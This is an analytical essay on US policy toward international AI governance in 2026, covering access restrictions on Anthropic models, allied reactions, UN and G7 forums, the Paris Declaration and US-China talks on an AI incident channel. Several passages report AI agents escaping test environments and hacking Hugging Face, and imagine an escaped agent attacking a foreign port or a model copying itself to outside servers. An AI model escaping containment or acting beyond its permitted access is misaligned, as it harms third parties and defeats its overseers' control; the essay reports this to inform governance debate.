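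The American government then ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters attributed the order to President Trump, while The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* attributed it to the Department of Commerce, which may have been carrying out the president's decision. The order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". American export law has a similar rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

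On Friday 12 June, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the order forced the company to do so. This was probably because an online company usually has its customers' email addresses and payment details but doesn't know their citizenship.

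The government did not explain the danger in detail. According to The National, Anthropic said the Department of Commerce was worried that someone might compromise the models and that the wrong people might get them. At a Pax Silica event later that month, Helberg did not answer questions about Anthropic, but he described American caution over advanced models as a way to protect "friends and partners around the world" from attack. The order had also cut off these partners, including organisations that had been using Mythos to defend themselves.

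### What the allies said

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following Monday. On his way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that losing access to advanced models could leave countries "extremely vulnerable".

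Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said he wanted to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7. Customers would own their models and data and run them on local computers, so an order from Washington could not cut off their access.

The order only partly explains these developments. The European Commission had presented a package to support home-grown technology earlier in June, and Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. France had begun moving its civil servants off Zoom and Microsoft Teams. These governments were already worried about depending on American companies, and the order gave them a strong example to cite.

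### The "trusted partners" idea

At the opening dinner in Evian on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked with the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about wider access to advanced models. The Jerusalem Post reported that the plan would let selected "trusted partners" use the models despite the restrictions on foreigners. A diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies.

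If the United States trusted France as a country, the French government could presumably decide which hospitals and power companies needed the model. If the United States instead trusted individual companies, an American official might be choosing between two French hospitals. The second method gives closer control over a dangerous model, but it requires far more staff and could look like favouritism.

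The executive order of 2 June had already used the term for those who may receive a covered model after the American government. The talks at Evian were therefore partly about whether foreigners could be included in the sequence of access that the United States had begun to set up, and how late in it they would come.

By September, the dispute was over who would test new models first, and the White House had asked that American agencies do so before Britain's institute. The June restrictions had evidently eased by then, since the request would have made little sense if foreigners were still barred from the most advanced models altogether. But even Britain, one of the closest allies and a founder of Pax Silica, had to wait until the administration changed its mind. Whatever arrangement followed the talks at Evian did not guarantee a trusted partner early access.

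### Access as an incentive

The United States could gain substantial cooperation by offering allies access to its models. A government that wants Mythos to protect its power grid has an immediate reason to accept conditions such as guarding the model against theft, keeping records of its use and sharing any flaws it finds. American officials could also ask it to run an agreed set of tests and report the results in a common format. A country can start using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its hospital networks the day it gets access. Standards committees have no comparable incentive to offer, since adopting ISO/IEC 42001 may take a few years to make trade easier.

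Security is also a decent reason to be selective about who gets access. If a model can find thousands of software flaws, the government has good reason to ask who will use it and how well they will protect it. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technology were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding.

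Access works as an incentive only if partners expect to keep it once they earn it. The June order cut off allies that had followed every American security rule as well as countries that had followed none, so following the rules did not protect a country's access.

A European power company might save $10 million a year by using an American model for its cyber defences, but lose $60 million if it were cut off without warning. If the company puts the chance of a cut-off at one in ten each year, its expected annual loss is $6 million and the model is still worth using. At one in five, the expected loss is $12 million, and the company would do better with a weaker model that it controls. Its choice changes because it trusts the US government less, even though the American model is just as good.

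The same arithmetic suggests a fairly modest remedy. Most of the $60 million comes from the lack of warning, so a firm promise of 90 days' notice, with exceptions for emergencies, could make the company willing to accept a higher risk of losing access. The government could also let existing defensive users keep their access while it reviewed new ones. Either measure would reduce the government's control, and officials who had just discovered a serious danger might regret that.

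The damage from the June episode is hard to measure. Less than two weeks after the order, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes Nina Schick, a strategist who works on sovereign AI, as saying that the EU was right to ally with the United States. So the distrust did not stop European governments from cooperating. But the declaration is non-binding, and a government can sign it while paying for a local alternative. Allies' spending would be better evidence of the damage. If they move their hospitals, power grids and ministries onto models that they can run themselves, the order will have done the United States considerable harm, even if they all stay in Pax Silica.

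### A Senate bill on coalitions for standards

Pax Silica does not require members to support open standards, and the Technology Prosperity Deals depend on whoever is in office. A Senate bill, S.3952, would put cooperation on standards into law. Two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, introduced it on 26 February 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would require the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology, who also directs NIST, to seek "alliances or coalitions with like-minded governments". These would support standards led by the private sector, encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States, and counter the influence of foreign adversaries. They would also share research and data and develop good cybersecurity practices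 for AI models. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis and make coordinating with foreign counterparts on testing one of its duties.

A country would have to meet several conditions to join:

- a high level of scientific and technological advancement
- support for the World Trade Organization's principles on international standards, such as openness and consensus
- sufficient protection of intellectual property, safety standards and approaches to managing risk
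- research security measures and export controls, coordinated with other members

The safety condition goes further than anything in Pax Silica's founding declaration. It is also slightly awkward for the United States, which would ask partners for "safety standards" while relying on voluntary ones at home. The bill does not specify whether a partner's standards must be compulsory, so officials could presumably accept voluntary ones.

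The condition on scientific advancement could exclude most developing countries. Kenya helped write and run tests in the International Network, but it might struggle to show a "high level" of advancement. The bill says it would not constrain separate engagement with emerging economies, so the United States could still work with Kenya outside the coalition, but Kenya would then learn of the coalition's positions after richer countries had agreed on them.

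China could not join until the United States Trade Representative found that it had complied with the commitments it made when it entered the World Trade Organization. The representative's reports have criticised China's record for years, so the condition would in effect exclude China for a long time. Even after that finding, four senior officials would have to justify cooperation with China to Congress in detail and explain how they would deal with human rights and the risk of losing technology. But the bill would not prohibit any person from taking part in an international standards body, so American engineers could keep working with Chinese ones in SC 42.

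Such a coalition could be effective there, since as few as eight votes may be enough to block a draft. But the bill also requires partners to support consensus, and a group that has already arranged its votes has less reason to listen to objections. Other countries might respond by forming their own groups. The effect would depend largely on whether the coalition used its meetings to improve drafts or only to arrange votes.

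The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

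## What the United States has signed and refused in international forums

A coalition like the one in the Senate bill would let the United States choose its partners. In the OECD, the G7, the United Nations and the AI summits, it has to negotiate with the other members or whoever the host invites. Almost nothing these forums produce is legally binding, but legislators copy their definitions into law and companies cite their principles when explaining how they manage risk.

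### The OECD's principles and definitions

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It works by consensus, so the United States can block a recommendation it dislikes. Recommendations are not legally binding, but members make a political commitment to try to follow them.

The United States endorsed the OECD's AI Principles in May 2019, during President Trump's first term. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, went to Paris to promote them as an approach democracies could share. He has since become the administration's main critic of global AI governance.

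Members revised the principles in May 2024 to account for general-purpose models. Among other changes, they agreed that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire an AI system that threatens to cause undue harm, but they did not settle who decides when the harm is serious enough.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more practical effect than its AI principles. The EU used nearly the same words in its AI Act, so lawyers deciding whether a bank's credit-scoring software counts as AI under European law work partly from language that American officials helped negotiate.

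### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 has no charter or permanent staff. The presidency rotates each year, the host sets the agenda, and the leaders publish only what all seven governments accept.

Under Japan's presidency, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It lists 11 voluntary actions, such as testing for risks before and after release, publishing a model's limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting models from theft. The Biden administration saw the code as a way to spread promises it had obtained from American companies that summer.

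At first nobody could tell which organisations were following the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which developers answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several that do not build frontier models.

The OECD doesn't audit the answers. A developer can report that it tests its models for biological risks without revealing how hard the tests were or what the results were. But a company that described tests it never ran would be taking a legal risk in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The company could avoid that risk by not reporting at all, so the threat of enforcement may discourage reporting as well as lying.

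The Trump administration has continued to take part in the G7's work on AI. In June 2025 it joined a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity, mostly about helping governments and small firms adopt the technology. A year later, the leaders met AI executives on the last day of their summit in Evian. Kirton (2026) noted in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that this was only the second formal session with business figures at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives in 2011. Brookings lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the guests, and argues that the G7 should accept an offer on AI standards but make it enforceable.

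G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* reports that they spent most of the summit on Ukraine and Iran. The promise of closer ties was also easy to make, because holding another meeting would be enough to keep it.

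### From sponsor to opponent at the United Nations

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly cannot bind countries with its resolutions, but it can create new bodies and pay for them. The Security Council has 15 members and can impose obligations on every country, but the United States is one of five members with a veto.

The United States wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. A few months later, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI skills in poorer countries.

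That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, an American official told the same council that the United States rejected global governance altogether.

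The dispute since then has centred on two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. In September 2024, UN members, including the United States, agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up both, and the General Assembly did so in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. They may not prescribe policies or cover military AI.

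The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and no other G7 member opposed the appointments or abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States requested the recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel already existed, so the vote mainly put the US objection on record.

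The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS) counts more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and wider access to AI (张, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*). The dialogue can't adopt rules. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so they don't have to negotiate a text that 170 countries would accept.

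The dialogue is most useful to countries without their own testing institute. An official from Bolivia could hear what the panel's scientists had found and ask a developer about it in person. But nobody at the meeting had to answer, and developers did not have to change anything.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to arrange a meeting on the 23rd about the risks of frontier AI. It was the council's first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Shortly before, the UN's new scientific panel had described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's chief executive spoke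 at the meeting.

American companies made some of the strongest calls for international action. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for assessing what frontier models can do and the risks they pose, and a quick system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a few narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for governments to verify what models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

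Speaking for the United States, Kratsios said that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. He accepted that governments would talk about AI, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

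Trump had been blunter in the General Assembly the day before, when he dismissed attempts to control AI internationally as a "globalist scheme" and said his country "totally rejects" them, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On the same day, the Dutch government published a call by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

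Like the United States, Russia wanted to keep control of AI at the national level. Its deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Either country could have vetoed a binding resolution, even if the other Security Council members had wanted one.

The American objection applies to less of what the companies requested than the speeches suggest. CAISI and its partners in the International Network are already working on a common method for measuring a model's capabilities, which doesn't require a new world body. Kratsios could have supported that part of Altman's proposal while rejecting an oversight body, but the published accounts of his remarks don't show that he did. He may get another chance in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband,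 told the council that the country would seek a single set of global safety standards that year.

### The AI summits

Britain started the AI summits in 2023 as a small meeting about frontier risks, and later hosts have made them much larger and broader. The host decides whom to invite, chooses the themes and drafts the final declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this informality limits the summits' long-term effect, because a host can drop its predecessor's priorities and no permanent staff follow up on governments' promises. It recommends a permanent secretariat and a separate track for technical work, so that big public events do not crowd out the discussion of frontier models.

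The United States signed the declarations from the first two AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, it joined the EU and 27 other countries, including China, in recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, it joined the EU and nine other countries in a declaration that prepared the way for the International Network. Developers made separate safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

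At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, three weeks after Trump returned to office. The closest the administration came to explaining the refusal was Vice President JD Vance's remark at the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

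Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The two refusals were therefore not a joint stand against regulation, although people often mention them together. A stronger text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign and made the statement even less attractive to Vance.

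At the New Delhi summit a year later, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His reason was that AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Yet the United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives and did not create a regulator or require tests.

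The United States had little reason to refuse the New Delhi declaration. American officials had come to promote exports, and India wanted a declaration about using AI for development. The text contained no obligations, and refusing to sign it would have annoyed a host and potential customer.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced a more demanding text than the summit statements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call.

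The first of the signatories' three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories want to build on existing work, including the International Network's. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository, using a standard format.

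The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. All signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Governments accepted that the law must clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

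The third commitment is to share information and warnings about serious incidents. Governments and companies would try to classify incidents the same way and report them to one another. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who should not have to fear retaliation for raising reasonable concerns.

Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six of the governments but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

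Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Other American companies signed without their government, as did Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn. The split between companies and government matters more in the American case because most frontier models come from the United States.

Suppose OpenAI wants to keep its promise by giving a new model to Britain's AI Security Institute for independent testing. OpenAI and Britain have both signed the declaration, but it would not prevent the White House from again asking for American tests to come first, as it did in September. Developers also promised to support evaluations only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An American signature would not have made the promise binding either, but it would have made it harder for the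 White House to defend a second interruption.

### Whether the declaration has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration "lacks teeth". Stanciuc also points out that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. The complaint is largely right, because the declaration has no deadlines, inspectors or penalties for companies that ignore it.

Under the shutdown promise, for example, a developer could build an excellent mechanism for stopping a training run and never decide what should trigger it. If a model began to copy itself to outside servers, the engineers could shut it down, but the declaration doesn't specify whether they would have to. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

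The commitment to comply with national safety standards could have more effect, but mostly in places that already have them. In the EU, it adds a public promise to duties that developers already have under the AI Act. In the United States, the standards are voluntary, and it is unclear what strict compliance with them would mean. The American companies could argue that the commitment gives them no new obligations to their own government.

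Even so, the declaration is more specific than most texts of its kind. Outsiders can check whether the repository exists and whether the companies put anything useful in it. If it is still empty at the end of 2027, critics will have a much stronger case than the wording alone gives them. A repository full of comparable results could give standards committees material they now lack, and might do more good than another paragraph about consequences.

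### The record in one place

The table lists the main texts and votes, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first treaty on the subject. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but a signature alone does not make a treaty binding.

| Text or vote | Date | American position | Reason or aim that officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Endorsed | A shared approach among democracies |
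| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Joined | To spread the voluntary promises of American companies |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | To cooperate on risks that cross borders |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | March 2024 | Sponsored | "to govern this technology rather than let it govern us" |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Signed | To cooperate on the science of AI safety |
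| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Signed | To protect human rights and democracy |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Refused | "excessive regulation" could kill the industry |
| G7 statement on AI and prosperity | June 2025 | Joined | To promote growth and adoption |
| Appointment of the UN scientific panel | February 2026 | Voted against | The panel exceeded the UN's mandate |
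| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | To promote adoption without "centralised control" |
| G7 pledge at Evian | June 2026 | Joined | None reported |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | November 2026 | Did not sign | None reported |

The United States accepted every text in the table from before the change of president in January 2025, and three of the six since. The change explains much of this pattern, but not why the Trump administration joined some texts and refused others.

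### Does Washington reject multilateral work as such?

In speeches at the Security Council in 2025 and later in New Delhi, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Trump used the same word in 2026. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank sympathetic to this position, summarised Kratsios's 2025 speech in *Kratsios On AI* as a firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI.

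The administration probably does not object to multilateral statements in general. While Macron was collecting signatures for the Paris Declaration, the foreign ministers of the other G7 countries were also in Paris, and the United States joined them in a long joint statement on Ukraine, Iran and other subjects. The British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) dates their meeting to 9 and 10 November.

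The United States has also recruited other countries to sign its own statements. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the American-led statement on AI opportunity and said, "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." He rejected a global framework in the same speech, which IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He evidently considered that position consistent with asking dozens of governments to sign a declaration about what global rules should avoid.

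### Does it accept technical work and reject central authority?

This reading is closer to what American officials say about themselves. In 2025, Kratsios offered to work with like-minded nations as an alternative to a centralised authority, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The United States takes part in SC 42, has supplied drafts to the International Network and has signed testing agreements with allies, but none of this gives a central body power over American developers.

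The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel on AI, even though the panel is about as technical as a UN body can be. The panel has no power over any developer and may not recommend policy.

Supporters of the American position can answer that international advice often comes before international rules. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. An official who feared the same sequence for AI might object at the scientific stage rather than wait for a treaty. Kratsios's worry that dialogue could "drift" suggests that he reasons this way. The argument is coherent, but it applies to almost any shared finding about risk, including CAISI's, because any such finding could one day support a rule.

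The U.S. decision to stay out of the Paris Declaration is a second reason to doubt that the administration objected only to central control. The declaration creates no central authority, and its signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. It leaves safety standards to national authorities, as Kratsios wants, and much of its first commitment describes work that CAISI already does.

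The United States may have objected to something else in the text. The signatories call for a clear regulatory framework and strict compliance with safety standards under official oversight, which implies regulation, though by national regulators. The New Delhi Declaration, which the United States endorsed, is no more technical than the Paris one, but it is mostly about spreading AI and its benefits.

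A narrower explanation that fits all six decisions since January 2025 is that the administration joins a text if it lets the US government decide the obligations of American developers and does not strengthen the UN's role in deciding them. The G7 statements and the New Delhi Declaration meet both conditions. The scientific panel fails the second, and both Paris texts are hard to reconcile with the first because they encourage other governments to regulate. This would also explain the American attempt to keep the ITU out of AI governance and ethics.

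With only six decisions, though, it is easy to find a rule that fits them afterwards. Some refusals may have had simpler causes, such as a poor relationship with the host or a text that arrived too late for agencies to review. The administration has not published a reason for the last refusal.

Britain's G20 presidency could provide a better test. Britain could propose a common method for measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, with no new institution and no promise to regulate. If the United States agreed, that would support the view that it accepts technical work. If it refused even that, the first reading would look much stronger. Britain could then add a clause requiring developers to pass a test based on this method before release, and see whether the American answer changed.

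The United States also loses influence when it declines to negotiate a text, because the drafting passes to governments that may know less about frontier models and care less about American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed a declaration that their government did not help finish. If other countries turn the shared evaluation framework into law, American officials will be objecting to definitions and tests they could have helped write.

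## Talks between the United States and China

China did not sign the Paris Declaration either. The United States deals with China on AI mostly bilaterally. Ten days after the Paris meeting, President Trump discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, and each government fears what the other would do, militarily or commercially, with a clear lead. Neither can inspect the other's laboratories. CAISI can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but not models that Chinese companies have trained and not released. Chinese officials know even less about closed American models, because no American developer is likely to give them the early access that Britain's institute gets. Accusations of theft make openness even harder. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese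 entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry, and each side published its own account. The two governments did not hold a second round under President Biden.

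Biden and Xi got a more definite result when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. It required little change from them, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine, and it included no inspections. But a general in either country can cite it if a colleague later proposes automating a launch.

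### The Washington summit

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the meeting had helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that the United States wanted the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

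Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both appear in the seventh item on the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' passages on AI, which match almost word for word.

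The American and Chinese accounts differ in small but significant ways. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". It also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

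China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump was less enthusiastic, saying at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments promised a "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before the summit. AI was therefore one item in a negotiation about tariffs and market access. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side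 in those negotiations, pushed for the incident channel the weekend before the summit.

The second exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since then. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the second exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

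The channel's status is no clearer. In a speech on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a considerable step, because even close allies found it hard to agree on how to test one model.

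The published results from Shenzhen are much vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that the technology "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. It uses the American term in Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese word for AI in Xi's, so Beijing may be willing to translate the new name without adopting it.

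The source for the phrase "minimum guardrails" is BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report by a financial news site. The phrase is not in either of Xinhua's reports, and neither government seems to have published a list of the guardrails. Because its origin is uncertain, the phrase is weak evidence of what the two governments agreed. Trump said that he and Xi were both strongly interested in superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

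The only named source for the understanding on military decisions is Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's two reports do not mention the agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
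| Washington: dialogue on risks and benefits | Published | Published |
| Washington: channel for incidents | Published | Published |
| Washington: both sides to say "super intelligence" | Published | Not in the official list |
| Shenzhen: keeping AI under human control | Bessent, beforehand, as a topic for the dialogue | Published as Xi's words |
| Shenzhen: "minimum guardrails" | Press report, origin unclear | Not in Xinhua's reports |
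| Shenzhen: humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Not in Xinhua's reports |

Bessent also described the military understanding in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would forbid automatic fire if AI controlled the gun, but the second would not. Neither version specifies how much a human must do, so an officer who has four seconds to approve a list of 200 targets could count as involved.

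Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to cover military decisions, so Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But an American diplomat trying to hold China to the understanding could cite only a television interview, whereas Biden's diplomats could cite Beijing's own text on nuclear weapons.

### How an incident channel would work

Berkowitz noted that some people have likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. That line was a pair of teleprinters, and the written messages gave each side time to translate and think, which would be just as useful now.

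An AI agent being tested by an American developer could escape from its test environment and start breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July. Chinese security staff would see an attack coming from American servers, and they might reasonably assume that the American government had ordered it unless someone told them otherwise.

The governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but the White House's published list doesn't define them. A national security test leaves a lot to the sender's judgement. An engineer in California might see the escape as a bug she fixed in an hour, even if it had stopped the cranes in China. A factual threshold would be easier to apply. For example,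 each side could promise to send an alert whenever a model has run without permission on computers outside its developer's control and may have reached the other country.

Before an alert could reach Beijing, the developer would have to tell the American government, which still depends heavily on voluntary arrangements with the companies. An official would then have to decide to pass it on, probably at night and with incomplete information. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but the people who understand cyberattacks work at the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and CAISI. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up centres in both capitals that would exchange notices of missile launches in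 fixed formats at any hour.

A channel for AI incidents could also fail because one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on an existing secure line. The line worked, but Beijing declined because China's leaders did not want to talk at that moment.

A useful first message could be short. It would identify the agent as American, explain that nobody had sent it on purpose, list the addresses it was using, and describe the best way to block it. The developer would not have to reveal how it trained the model. But if the agent had broken in through a flaw that nobody else knew about, a warning would give Chinese intelligence a new way into every system with that flaw, including American ones. Officials might delay the message until they had repaired their own systems, and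 by then the port could have been shut for a week.

Chinese engineers could check part of the American account by comparing the addresses with their own records and seeing whether the attack stopped when the Americans said it would. They could not confirm that the attack was an accident, because that evidence would be inside an American laboratory. A government could launch a deliberate attack and then report it as an escaped test. The only real protection against this is a record of true alerts built up over years, which a single lie would destroy.

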